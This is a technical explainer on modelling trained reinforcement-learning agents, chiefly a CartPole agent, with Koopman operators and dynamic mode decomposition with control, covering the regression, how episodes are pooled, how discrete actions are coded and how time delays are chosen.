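# Linear models of trained reinforcement-learning agents: Koopman operators and dynamic mode decomposition with control

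## A trained agent as a control system

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. Once trained, the agent forms a feedback loop with its environment, the system it acts on. The environment's state determines the agent's action, and the action changes the state. Control engineers have long worked with such loops. When a loop is linear, they can calculate from two matrices whether a disturbance dies out and which states the inputs can reach. The loops that trained agents form are almost never linear, and their controller, the agent, is usually a neural network that nobody designed by hand.

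A small, recent line of research nonetheless fits a linear model to recordings of such a loop. It uses dynamic mode decomposition with control (DMDc), a form of least-squares regression, and the fitted matrices describe the agent's behaviour. The theoretical justification for using a linear model is the Koopman operator, which re-expresses a nonlinear system as a linear one in a larger set of coordinates.

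### The vocabulary, with CartPole as the example

CartPole is a simulated cart on a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top. The task is to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The details below are for the version in Gymnasium, a standard library of test environments, and come from its documentation page, *Cart Pole*.

The *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An *observation* is the information the agent receives about the state. In CartPole the agent receives all four numbers, so the observation is the same as the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this simplification as common. An *action* is a push of fixed force to the left or right, and the agent must push at every step. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The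 *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each step, which in CartPole is always +1. An *episode* is one run of the task. It starts with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and it ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. A step lasts 0.02 seconds, according to the constants in an OCaml port of CartPole, so a full episode lasts ten seconds.

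*Training* repeats a cycle that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as common to most reinforcement-learning algorithms: the agent observes a state, acts, and then observes the next state and the reward. The algorithm uses many such steps to adjust the policy so that it collects more reward. Two training algorithms matter for what follows. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), alternates between collecting data with the current policy and running several rounds of optimisation on those data. Its objective removes the incentive to move the probability of any action more than a set fraction from its old value; 20 per cent worked best in their tests. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) runs several copies of the agent in parallel, waits for each to finish a short segment of experience, and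 then makes one update averaged over all of them. OpenAI describes it as the synchronous form of A3C, which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues presented in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Schulman and colleagues used a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units each for their simulated robots. A CartPole network with the same hidden layers, four inputs and two outputs would have about 4,600 parameters, and nobody could work out how the pole moves by reading a list of them.

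The reward is not much more informative. Its sum over a CartPole episode is the number of steps the agent lasted, so two agents that both reach 500 get the same total, even if one holds the pole nearly still and the other lets it swing ten degrees to each side. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, 2026), the central paper on the subject, addresses this problem. Redman notes that quantitative accounts of what an agent has learned can require expert knowledge of the task, and that even in simple environments the usual approach relies on heuristics about which states the agent visits. Redman proposes fitting a linear model to the agent's trajectories and describing the agent's behaviour by properties of that model, chiefly how fast it grows or decays and how many directions its inputs can reach. Redman hopes that these properties can serve as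 "hidden progress measures", quantities that show a change during training while the reward still looks flat, and reports one such case on CartPole.

### The environment map, the policy and the closed loop

Three mathematical objects are easy to run together here. The first is the environment map $g$, which gives the next state from the current state and action:

$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t).$$

In CartPole, $g$ is a few lines of mechanics. In the equations that the OCaml port copies from Gymnasium, with the constants filled in, the pole's angular acceleration is

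$$\ddot\theta = \frac{9.8\sin\theta - q\cos\theta}{0.5\left(\tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{1}{11}\cos^2\theta\right)}, \qquad q = \frac{\pm 10 + 0.05\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{1.1},$$

where the sign of the 10 is the direction of the push. The sines, cosines and squared velocity make $g$ nonlinear.

The policy $m$ gives the action from the state, $a_t = m(s_t)$. Substituting it into $g$ yields the closed loop,

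$$F(s) = g(s, m(s)),$$

which takes a state and returns the next one, with no action left to specify. Training changes $m$, and through $m$ it changes $F$. It never changes $g$: the pole is as heavy after a million steps of training as before. When someone says that an agent's dynamics became more stable during training, the statement can only be about $F$. A reader who goes to Redman's paper should know that it writes the environment map with two arguments in its first equation and later as a map from states to states, which is the form of $F$.

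The formula for $F$ assumes a policy that always picks the same action in the same state. As Redman acknowledges, most modern agents instead sample actions from probabilities that the network outputs. The next state is then random too, even though $g$ is deterministic. Redman studies only environments where $g$ is deterministic and does not change over time, and where the agent observes the full state.

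A deterministic policy creates a different complication in CartPole. The policy switches from "left" to "right" at a boundary in the state space. By the equations above, two nearly identical states on opposite sides of this boundary have angular velocities that differ by about 0.6 radians per second one step later, more than ten times the largest angular velocity at the start of an episode. $F$ is therefore discontinuous at the boundary, while $g$ is smooth for a given push. This is one argument for a model that keeps the action as a separate input instead of absorbing it into the state.

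### Linear systems and their eigenvalues

A linear system with an input has the form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t,$$

where $x$ is a vector that describes the state, $u$ is a vector of inputs, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. $A$ carries the state forward when the input is zero, and $B$ adds the effect of the input. Doubling both the starting state and every input doubles the whole trajectory, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. Nonlinear systems lack this property. There is no general theory that characterises them, whereas eigenvalues and eigenvectors characterise a linear system completely, as Brunton, Budišić and colleagues (2021), in *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems*, point out.

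An eigenvector of $A$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $A$ only rescales, so $Av = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If the input is zero and the state starts along $v$, the state after $t$ steps is $\lambda^t$ times its starting value. For nearly every matrix, any starting state is a sum of eigenvectors, so the motion is a sum of such terms. An eigenvalue of 0.98 shrinks a deviation by two per cent a step, which halves it in about 34 steps ($0.98^{34} \approx 0.50$), or 0.7 seconds of CartPole. An eigenvalue of 1.02 doubles a deviation in about 35 steps, and an eigenvalue of 1 leaves it unchanged.

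Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which make the system oscillate. In the form $\lambda = re^{i\omega}$, the size $r$ sets the growth or decay, and the angle $\omega$ sets how far the oscillation advances in one step. With $r = 0.98$ and $\omega = 0.1$ radians, one full swing takes about 63 steps, during which the amplitude falls to 28 per cent of its starting value. A negative real eigenvalue produces the fastest possible oscillation, with a change of sign at every step.

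Linear systems also show how much $g$ and $F$ can differ. Near the upright position and with no push, CartPole's equations reduce to a linear system with eigenvalues of about 1.08 and 0.92 for the pole and two equal to 1 for the freely rolling cart. (These figures come from linearising the equations by hand; Redman does not give them.) The 1.08 means that a small tilt doubles in nine steps, under a fifth of a second. In a one-dimensional version, $x_{t+1} = 1.08\,x_t + u_t$, a controller that pushes back in proportion to the deviation, $u_t = -0.10\,x_t$, gives $x_{t+1} = 0.98\,x_t$. The environment is still unstable, with its eigenvalue of 1.08, but someone who observes only $x$ sees it decay by a factor of 0.98 per step. In matrix form, a controller $u_t = Kx_t$ turns $A$ into $A + BK$. The pair $A, B$ corresponds to $g$, $K$ to $m$, and $A + BK$ to $F$.

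Redman similarly uses eigenvalues to tell behaviours apart. The example is LunarLander, another standard test environment, in which the agent fires engines to land a small craft on a marked patch of ground. A slow, controlled descent should yield eigenvalues with sizes just below 1, while falling and hovering should each have their own pattern. Redman presents this as a schematic, so it illustrates what the method looks for but is not evidence.

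### The Koopman operator

All of this applies to linear systems, and $F$ is not one. Koopman's idea was to stop following the state and to follow functions of the state. Let $f$ be any rule that assigns a number to each state, such as the pole's angle, the square of that angle, or the energy. The literature calls $f$ an *observable*, a word unrelated to whether the agent observes it. The Koopman operator $U$ turns $f$ into a new function, whose value at $s$ is the value that $f$ will have one step later:

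$$(Uf)(s) = f(F(s)).$$

$U$ is linear whatever $F$ is. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, a tutorial for control engineers, prove it in one line. For two functions $f$ and $h$ and two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$U(\alpha f + \beta h)(s) = \alpha f(F(s)) + \beta h(F(s)) = \alpha\,(Uf)(s) + \beta\,(Uh)(s).$$

The argument uses nothing about $F$, because $F$ sits inside the brackets and the sum is taken outside them. $U$ therefore has eigenvalues in the ordinary sense. A function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(F(s)) = \lambda\varphi(s)$ is an *eigenfunction*: along any trajectory its value multiplies by $\lambda$ at each step, however tangled the trajectory looks in the original coordinates. Since the definition contains $F$, the operator belongs to the closed loop, and a newly trained policy means a new $U$. (Treating the action as a free input takes an extension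 of the theory.)

A small example from Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Koopman Invariant Subspaces and Finite Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, shows the mechanism. With convenient numbers it reads

$$x_1 \mapsto 0.9\,x_1, \qquad x_2 \mapsto 0.5\,x_2 + 0.31\,x_1^2.$$

The square makes the system nonlinear. Starting from $(1, 0)$, one step leads to $(0.9, 0.31)$; starting from twice that point, $(2, 0)$, it leads to $(1.8, 1.24)$, and the second coordinate has quadrupled where a linear system would have doubled it. Now add the square as a third coordinate, $y = (x_1, x_2, x_1^2)$. The new coordinate evolves by a simple rule, because $(0.9\,x_1)^2 = 0.81\,x_1^2$, and so

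$$y_{t+1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{bmatrix} y_t .$$

This is exact, not an approximation near a point. The eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81, so all deviations decay. The nonlinearity is now in the step from $x$ to $y$, called *lifting*. For example, $(2, 0)$ lifts to $(2, 0, 4)$, which is not twice $(1, 0, 1)$, the lift of $(1, 0)$.

### Why a computer needs an approximation

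One added coordinate is enough in this example because squaring $0.9\,x_1$ gives a multiple of $x_1^2$. Most lists of coordinates grow without end. For the map $x \mapsto x^2$, predicting $x$ requires $x^2$, predicting $x^2$ requires $x^4$, and so on. CartPole's sines and cosines also keep requiring new coordinates. The operator acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions, but a computer can store only a finite matrix.

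The right choice of function sometimes gives an exact linear model. For positive $x$, the logarithm doubles at each step of $x \mapsto x^2$, so one coordinate is enough. But Brunton and colleagues (2016) describe an obstacle when the list of functions must include the state itself. A finite linear system has either a single resting point or a whole line or plane of them, so a system with several isolated resting points, such as $x \mapsto x^2$ with its two at 0 and 1, has no exact finite linear model that contains the state. Brunton and colleagues call exact models of this sort "quite rare".

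A computer can approximate $U$ by fixing a finite list of functions and replacing $Uf$, for each function $f$ on the list, with the closest combination of functions on the same list. The result is a matrix, and its quality depends on how close the list is to being closed under $U$, meaning that every $Uf$ is exactly such a combination. Mezić and colleagues quantify this for the system $x_1 \mapsto 0.9\,x_1$, $x_2 \mapsto 0.4(\sin x_2 + x_1^2) + 0.01\,x_2^2$. The list $1, x_1, x_1^2$ is closed but leaves out $x_2$. Adding $x_2$ brings the worst relative error over one step to 4.8 per cent, and adding $x_2^2$ as well raises it to 82.3 per cent.

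The longer list does worse because the figure is a worst case over every function that the list can form. Adding a function cannot worsen the best one-step prediction of $x_2$ itself, since the old combination is still available. The error comes from the added function $x_2^2$, whose next value the list cannot express, and it spreads to the other coordinates when the model runs for several steps on its own output. The coordinate that stands for $x_2^2$ may then no longer equal the square of any real number. An eigenvalue computed from such a matrix is an eigenvalue of the approximation, and how close it is to an eigenvalue of $U$ depends on the list.

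### From Koopman to DMDc

Koopman introduced the operator in 1931 for Hamiltonian systems, the energy-conserving systems of classical mechanics, and extended the theory with von Neumann a year later. In that setting every eigenvalue has size 1 and nothing decays, so the theory could not describe a controller that makes deviations die out. In a 2021 review, Brunton and colleagues credit Mezić and collaborators with extending it to systems that lose energy and to non-smooth ones. They say that Mezić's 2005 paper introduced the decomposition of measurements into parts that each evolve with one Koopman eigenvalue. Schmid had separately devised dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) for fluid mechanics. It takes successive snapshots of a flow, fits the single matrix that best maps each snapshot to the next, and computes that matrix's eigenvalues. Rowley, Mezić and colleagues connected DMD to the Koopman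 operator in 2009, which justified using DMD on nonlinear systems. Plain DMD has no term for an input, so if someone steers the flow during the recording, the matrix mixes the flow's own motion with the effect of the steering. In 2016 Proctor, Brunton and Kutz added a second matrix for the input, creating DMD with control (DMDc), the algorithm that Redman applies to trained agents.

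## Fitting A and B from recorded states and actions

DMDc uses recorded states and inputs to find the matrices $A$ and $B$ that best predict each state from the previous state and input. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz designed it for systems whose equations are unknown (*Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, 2014, the draft of their 2016 article). In one of their examples, a disease spreads during a vaccination campaign, the state is the number of infections in each place, and the input is the number of vaccinations. For a trained agent, the input is the action. The algebra is the same when a lifted state $z$ replaces the state $x$, as in Redman's fits.

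### The regression

A recording of $m$ states, with $n$ numbers in each, contains $m-1$ transitions. Each transition has an input with $l$ numbers. DMDc arranges them as the columns of three matrices:

$$X = [x_1\; x_2 \cdots x_{m-1}], \qquad X' = [x_2\; x_3 \cdots x_m], \qquad \Upsilon = [u_1\; u_2 \cdots u_{m-1}].$$

Column $k$ of $X'$ is the state one step after column $k$ of $X$, and column $k$ of $\Upsilon$ is the input that acted in between. The linear model then reads $X' \approx AX + B\Upsilon$. Stacking the states on top of the inputs turns the two unknown matrices into one:

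$$X' \approx [A\;\; B]\begin{bmatrix} X \\ \Upsilon \end{bmatrix} = G\,\Omega.$$

Real data almost never satisfy this exactly, so DMDc chooses the $G$ that minimizes the sum of squared errors over all transitions and state variables. The solution is $G = X'\Omega^{+}$, where $\Omega^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. This is ordinary linear regression, done once for each state variable. In CartPole, the first row of $G$ contains the coefficients that predict the cart's next position from the four current state variables and the action.

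A one-variable example shows how fitting separates the effect of $A$ from that of $B$. Suppose the variable goes from 2 to 3 with input 0, and then from 3 to 5.5 with input 1. The first transition gives $2a = 3$, so $a = 1.5$. The second gives $4.5 + b = 5.5$, so $b = 1$. If the input had been 0 both times, the recording would have contained no information about $b$.

The pseudoinverse comes from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors the stacked matrix as $\Omega = U\Sigma V^*$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in the combined space of states and inputs. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how far the data extend along each direction. DMDc keeps the $p$ largest singular values, with the matching columns of $U$ and $V$, and a tilde marks what it keeps. Then $\Omega^{+} \approx \tilde V \tilde\Sigma^{-1} \tilde U^*$. Each column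 of $\tilde U$ has $n + l$ entries, of which the first $n$ belong to the state and the last $l$ to the input. Cutting $\tilde U$ after row $n$ into $\tilde U_1$ and $\tilde U_2$ separates the two answers:

$$A \approx X'\tilde V\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\tilde U_1^*, \qquad B \approx X'\tilde V\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\tilde U_2^*.$$

The factor $\tilde\Sigma^{-1}$ divides by the singular values. If the data barely vary along some direction, its singular value is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies any noise there. Truncation removes such directions. Ridge regularisation is a gentler option that replaces $1/\sigma$ with $\sigma/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)$ for a small constant $\lambda$, so the weight of a weak direction goes to zero instead of infinity. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for comparing systems that receive inputs, includes this term in its DMDc pseudocode. Mezić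 and colleagues also use it in their tutorial.

### The second SVD and the reduced state

Proctor and colleagues designed the algorithm for states with a great many entries. One of their tests uses a grid of 128 by 128 points, for which $A$ would have 268 million entries. Only five spatial patterns are active in the simulation, so a model of those patterns alone would be far smaller.

Plain DMD takes its smaller coordinates from the SVD of $X$. DMDc cannot reuse $\tilde U$ in this way, because the columns of $\tilde U$ mix states with inputs. It therefore performs a second SVD, of $X' \approx \hat U\hat\Sigma\hat V^*$, and keeps $r$ directions. The reduced state is $\tilde x = \hat U^* x$, and the reduced matrices are

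$$\tilde A = \hat U^* X'\tilde V\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\tilde U_1^*\hat U, \qquad \tilde B = \hat U^* X'\tilde V\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\tilde U_2^*.$$

$\tilde A$ is $r \times r$ and $\tilde B$ is $r \times l$. The two SVDs have separate ranks, $p$ and $r$, and $p is normally larger. If $r$ is large enough to keep all of $X'$, then $\tilde A$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full $A$, because $A$ maps every state into the span of $\hat U$. A smaller $r$ can change the eigenvalues.

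An agent's state is small by comparison. CartPole's state has four variables, and there are thousands of recorded transitions, so there is nothing to compress until the analyst adds past states to each column of the data matrix.

PyDMD, the Python library that Redman uses, follows these formulas, but its source code keeps $\tilde A$ in the reduced coordinates while multiplying $\tilde B$ by $\hat U$ to return $B$ in the original ones. The controllability matrix multiplies powers of $A$ by $B$, so it needs both in the same coordinates. If $r < n$, the multiplication fails because the shapes do not match, but if $r = n$, it runs and gives a wrong product without any error message.

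### Known B, and no B at all

If the analyst already knows $B$, the fit is simpler. The known effect of the inputs moves to the left-hand side, $X' - B\Upsilon \approx AX$, and only $A$ remains:

$$A \approx (X' - B\Upsilon)\tilde V\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\tilde U^*,$$

where the SVD is now that of $X$ alone. Proctor and colleagues call this assumption idealistic for most complex systems. It is less so for a simulated environment, whose equations are available. By CartPole's equations, a push to the right near the upright position adds about 0.20 to the cart's velocity in one step and takes about 0.29 from the pole's angular velocity, and a push to the left does the opposite. At the 12-degree limit the effect on the pole is only about 2.5 per cent weaker, so a constant $B$ describes the pushes well. (These figures are a hand calculation; Redman fits $B$ from the data.) A known $B$ also rescues the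 case in which a proportional controller makes the input an exact multiple of the state.

When every input is zero, the formula reduces to plain DMD. When the inputs are not zero, DMD generally returns a different $A$, and a short derivation gives the difference. The errors of a least-squares fit have no linear relation to the states. Multiplying $X' = AX + B\Upsilon + \text{errors}$ by $X^{+}$ therefore removes the errors, and if neither fit truncates anything and the rows of $X$ are linearly independent,

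$$A_{\text{DMD}} = A + B\hat K, \qquad \hat K = \Upsilon X^{+}.$$

$\hat K$ gives the best linear prediction of the input from the state. Huang and colleagues derive an equivalent relation. DMD therefore agrees with DMDc when the inputs have no linear relation to the states.

A tutorial for another Python library, PyKoopman's *Dynamic mode decomposition with control on a 2D linear system*, gives a numerical example of this. The system is $x_1 \mapsto 1.5\,x_1 + u$, $x_2 \mapsto 0.1\,x_2$, and the inputs range from −4 to 5. Plain DMD returns 2.17 where the true entry is 1.5, and −1.00 where the true entry is 0. Regressing the inputs on the states, which the tutorial does not do, gives $u \approx 0.67\,x_1 - 1.00\,x_2$, which accounts for both errors. Because this relation is only approximate and the data have no noise, DMDc can recover both $A$ and $B$ exactly from the same recording.

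### Joining many episodes

Agent data come in many short recordings. At each checkpoint during training, Redman runs 100 new trials and fits one model to all of them. The trials last at most 200 steps in CartPole, 1,000 in LunarLander, and 500 in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a two-link arm above a given height. Many trials end sooner, for example when the pole falls in CartPole.

Transitions from different episodes can be pooled because the sum of squared errors does not depend on the order of the columns. The analyst can shuffle the transitions as long as $X$, $X'$ and $\Upsilon$ keep the same order. But each pair of columns in $X$ and $X'$ must be a real transition, because DMDc assumes that every pair obeys the same one-step map. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026), a paper on recurrent neural networks, states this condition explicitly. An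 episode with $T$ actions has $T + 1$ states and contributes $T$ pairs, so its first state appears only in $X$ and its last only in $X'$.

Concatenating all the episodes and then shifting the whole matrix by one column is a mistake, because it pairs the last state of each episode with the first state of the next. The data then contain false transitions in which a fallen pole becomes upright in a fiftieth of a second.

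A few such pairs can badly distort the fit. In a made-up example, a single variable starts at 0.05 and grows by 10 per cent a step until it passes 0.2 after 15 steps, roughly like a pole angle in radians that nobody corrects. The correct fit gives an eigenvalue of 1.1. If many copies of this episode are joined end to end, one pair in 16 is false, because it leads from the largest value back to 0.05. The least-squares eigenvalue then falls to 0.94, so the fit describes a growing system as a decaying one. The mean squared error over one step is only 0.0017. Redman requires a reconstruction error below 0.01, and this fit would pass a limit of that size.

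The damage from false pairs would also vary with the agent's skill, because skill affects episode length. One hundred episodes laid end to end contain 99 false pairs, which is nearly 5 per cent of all pairs if each episode lasts 20 steps and about 0.5 per cent if each lasts 200. CartPole episodes get longer as the agent improves, so the fitted eigenvalues could drift over training merely because false pairs become rarer. Acrobot episodes get shorter as the agent improves, so the share of false pairs would rise.

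Software packages differ in how they handle separate episodes. The fitting method in PyDMD takes one matrix of states and one of inputs, pairs each state with the next, and has no argument for marking the end of an episode. A user with many episodes can build $X$ and $X'$ separately and pass them to the lower-level routine that does the calculation. In pykoop, *Dmdc* accepts either an episode label for each time step or an $X$ and $X'$ that the user has prepared. Without labels, pykoop also treats all the time steps as one episode. If the analyst stacks past states, each stack must also stay within one episode, because neighbouring samples from two episodes "did not take place one timestep apart" (pykoop, *EpisodeDependentLiftingFn*).

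Redman's paper does not explain how the 100 trials were joined or whether the agents sampled their actions or always took the most probable one. The code Redman published on GitHub should show both. How the agents chose their actions matters because DMDc works best with inputs that vary independently of the state. In a typical exercise, the analyst ensures this by choosing the inputs, as in PyKoopman's *Extended DMD with control for Van der Pol oscillator*, which uses 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, all driven by random inputs. An agent that samples its actions provides some of this randomness, which is lost if it always takes the most probable one.

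Even correct pooling gives long episodes more weight. If one episode lasts 200 steps and ten others last 20 each, the long one contributes half of the pairs. The fitted model then reflects the average time step, which may look quite different from the average episode. A successful CartPole agent makes this worse by producing thousands of nearly identical transitions around the upright position. As a possible remedy, Mezić and colleagues cut each trajectory into windows of 20 steps, group similar windows, and keep one from each group. Their 800 windows yield 16,000 one-step pairs that cover the range of recorded behaviour more evenly. Each window comes from a single trajectory.

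### Discrete actions and the hidden constant

CartPole labels its two actions 0 and 1. If the label itself served as the input, $Bu$ would be zero for every push to the left, although a push to the left is exactly as strong as a push to the right. Redman suspected that this would make the model harder to fit and used *one-hot coding* instead, which gives each action its own component:

$$u_{\text{left}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad u_{\text{right}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

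$B$ then has two columns, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and $Bu$ equals one or the other.

Using the bare label as the input makes the model mispredict the pole's angular velocity. A push to the left adds 0.29 and a push to the right subtracts 0.29. With a single coefficient $b$ and no constant term, the model adds nothing for left and $b$ for right. If the pushes are unrelated to the state, the best choice is $b = -0.29$, which is correct for every push to the right and off by 0.29 for every push to the left. Labels of −1 and +1 would solve the problem in CartPole, where the two pushes mirror each other. One-hot coding also works when the actions have unrelated effects.

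It has a side effect that Redman does not discuss. Exactly one component is 1 at every step, so the components always sum to 1, and the input can be rewritten as

$$Bu = \frac{b_1 + b_2}{2} + (u_1 - u_2)\,\frac{b_1 - b_2}{2}.$$

The difference $u_1 - u_2$ is +1 for left and −1 for right. The term $(b_1 - b_2)/2$ is the effect of the choice. The term $(b_1 + b_2)/2$ is the same for both actions, so the model contains a constant offset even though it is written as purely linear.

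In CartPole the offset should be close to zero near the upright position, because the left and right pushes cancel. A large offset in a fitted model would have to come from the data, for instance from an agent that spends most of its time on one side of the track. LunarLander needs an offset because gravity changes the craft's vertical velocity by the same amount at every step, whichever engine fires. Without an offset, the model would have to represent this change as an effect of the state. With four actions, the offset is the average of the four columns of $B$, and each action's effect is its column's deviation from that average. The deviations sum to zero, so only three are independent.

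The constant offset affects the interpretation of $A$ and $B$. No action in LunarLander has an input of zero, since even "do nothing" has a component equal to 1. The motion that $A$ alone produces is therefore never a motion of the craft. $A$ still describes how the difference between two trajectories evolves when both receive the same actions, because the offset cancels. The columns of $B$ include the offset, so a count of the directions that inputs can reach may include one that the agent cannot influence.

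The constant can also make the fit ambiguous. If the lifted state already includes a constant function, its row of $\Omega$ equals the sum of the one-hot rows, so the data cannot determine how much of the offset belongs to $A$ and how much to $B$. Mezić and colleagues have a similar duplication in one of their models and drop the constant from the part that contains the inputs. In PyDMD, an exact duplicate also causes a numerical problem, because unless the user truncates $\Omega$, the code divides by every singular value, including one that would be zero but for rounding error.

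### States and inputs on different scales

Multiplying all inputs by 100 should not materially change a model. In the full least-squares fit, it shrinks $B$ by a factor of 100 and leaves $A$ and all the predictions the same. With truncation, the same rescaling can change $A$ and the predictions, because the SVD of $\Omega$ ranks directions by size, which depends on units and on the number of rows.

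Huang and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a single SVD of the stacked matrix can bias the estimates of both $A$ and $B$. They are mainly concerned with time delays. If the analyst stacks many past states but only the current input, the state block grows until it dominates the SVD, and truncation may then discard the inputs. Redman adds delays only to the state, which is the arrangement Huang and colleagues caution against.

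In CartPole the imbalance could go the other way. Suppose a hypothetical agent holds the pole nearly still, so that each state variable has a typical size of 0.05. If four states of four variables each are stacked, the squares of the state variables add up to $16 \times 0.05^2 = 0.04$ per column, while the squares of a one-hot input always add up to 1. The two input rows then hold 96 per cent of the total. A truncation rule that keeps 95 per cent could keep only two directions, both made up almost entirely of inputs, and the fitted $A$ would be close to zero. A real agent's state variables also shrink as it learns to balance the pole, which alone could change the result of a truncated fit. According to PyDMD's *DMD with control*, the library does not truncate $\Omega$ by default, so the problem does not arise in the first SVD.

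One precaution is to rescale the states and inputs before the fit. For a simulated motor, Mezić and colleagues multiply the two state variables by 0.1 and 0.004 and the input by 0.25, which brings all three to a similar size. Huang and colleagues apply the same number of delays to the inputs as to the states. *Modeling of Non-linear Dynamics of Lithium-ion Batteries via Delay-Embedded Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2026) describes a similar matrix of past inputs. Delaying one-hot actions adds redundant rows, because the entries of each delayed copy also sum to 1. Five copies of a two-action input fill ten rows but have a rank of at most six.

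The main remedy of Huang and colleagues is to take separate SVDs of the states and inputs, choose a rank for each, and run the regression in the reduced coordinates. This prevents either block from dominating the other. They recommend it on the assumption that states and inputs are nearly uncorrelated, which is doubtful for an agent, because its policy computes the action from the state. The final regression must therefore fit both blocks jointly. Inverting each block separately would be faster, but without truncation it gives $A = X'X^{+}$, the plain DMD matrix, which mixes the effect of the agent's actions into the state dynamics.

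## Choosing the time delays

Redman's lifted state consists of the current recorded state stacked on top of a few earlier ones, with no squares, sines or other computed functions. This technique is called time-delay embedding, and the analyst only has to choose how many states to stack.

### Building the stack

A stack with $c$ copies of the state is

$$z_t = \begin{bmatrix} x_t \\ x_{t-1} \\ \vdots \\ x_{t-c+1} \end{bmatrix}.$$

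Redman uses 4 delays for CartPole and 5 for Acrobot and LunarLander, but does not say whether these numbers include the current state. Software packages and papers differ on this. In a derivation by Huang and colleagues, $d$ delays give $d+1$ copies of the state, because the current state is added to the delayed ones. Arbabi and Mezić (2016), in *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties*, include the current state in the count, so their embedding of dimension $m$ has $m$ copies. Depending on the convention, CartPole's four state variables give a $z$ of length 16 or 20, Acrobot's six give 30 or 36, and LunarLander's eight give 40 or 48.

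One step later, every copy moves down one place and the oldest drops out. The only new content of $z_{t+1}$ is $x_{t+1}$, so the model amounts to

$$x_{t+1} \approx A_1 x_t + A_2 x_{t-1} + \cdots + A_c x_{t-c+1} + B_1 u_t.$$

Without truncation, the other rows of $A$ contain only zeros and ones and copy old values. A CartPole model with four copies of the state has 16 rows, of which 4 make predictions and 12 copy old values.

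The copying rows have no error, so they lower any error averaged over the whole stack. In CartPole, each push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.20 and the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29. By a rough calculation, a useless model that always predicts no change would have a mean squared error of about 0.03 over the four state variables, but only 0.008 over all 16 entries of the stack, which is below Redman's limit of 0.01. Redman does not state which entries the reconstruction error covers. Scoring only the newest state would ensure that the copied entries do not lower the error.

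Stacking also leaves less data for fitting the model. An episode with $T$ actions yields $T$ pairs without delays but only $T+1-c$ with $c$ copies, because the first $c-1$ steps lack the history needed to fill a stack. With five copies, a CartPole episode that fails after 20 steps loses a fifth of its pairs, while one that lasts 200 steps loses 2 per cent.

### Recovering hidden variables

Suppose a camera records the angle of a pendulum but not its speed. Predicting the next angle requires two successive angles, because their difference gives the speed and direction of the swing, which a single angle does not.

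Takens's embedding theorem generalises this. *Chaos as an Intermittently Forced Linear System* (Brunton, Brunton and colleagues, 2016) explains that, under certain conditions, delayed values of a single measurement can trace out a smoothly deformed copy of a system's attractor, the set of states on which the system settles. Each point of the copy corresponds to one point of the original, so the stack of delayed values identifies the full state even if most of its variables were not measured. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (Colbrook, 2023) gives an example from fluid mechanics, in which DMD recovers leading eigenvalues of the entire flow past a cylinder from 100 time-shifted copies of the horizontal velocity at a single point behind it.

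The conditions can fail. According to *A multichannel generalization of the HAVOK method* (2025), if a measurement stays the same under a symmetry of the system, a reconstruction from it cannot distinguish states related by that symmetry. For example, two mirror-image swings of a pendulum always have the same tip height, so adding more delayed copies of the height cannot reveal whether the pendulum is on the left or the right.

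Takens's theorem applies to systems without external inputs. Extensions to forced systems also require the inputs. For example, a pendulum's angle might change because of its speed or because of a push, and we can tell which only from a record of the pushes.

### Making the dynamics closer to linear

Delays can help even when nothing is hidden. The system $x_1 \mapsto 0.9\,x_1$, $x_2 \mapsto 0.5\,x_2 + 0.31\,x_1^2$ became exactly linear once $x_1^2$ joined the list of coordinates. A delayed copy of $x_2$ does the same job, and nobody has to compute a square. Write $w$ for $x_2$. The difference $w_t - 0.5\,w_{t-1}$ equals 0.31 times the previous value of $x_1^2$, and $x_1^2$ shrinks by a factor of 0.81 each step. Therefore

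$$w_{t+1} = 0.5\,w_t + 0.81\,(w_t - 0.5\,w_{t-1}) = 1.31\,w_t - 0.405\,w_{t-1}.$$

This is exact, and its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.81, two of the three that the lifted model had.

Arbabi and Mezić give the general argument. The Koopman operator $U$ advances an observable $f$ by one step, so a stack of successive values of $f$ contains the values of $f, Uf, U^2f, \dots$ at the oldest state in the stack. If $f$ belongs to a $k$-dimensional space of functions that is closed under $U$, a stack of $k$ values is enough. In the example, $k$ is 2 and the space consists of all linear combinations of $x_2$ and $x_1^2$.

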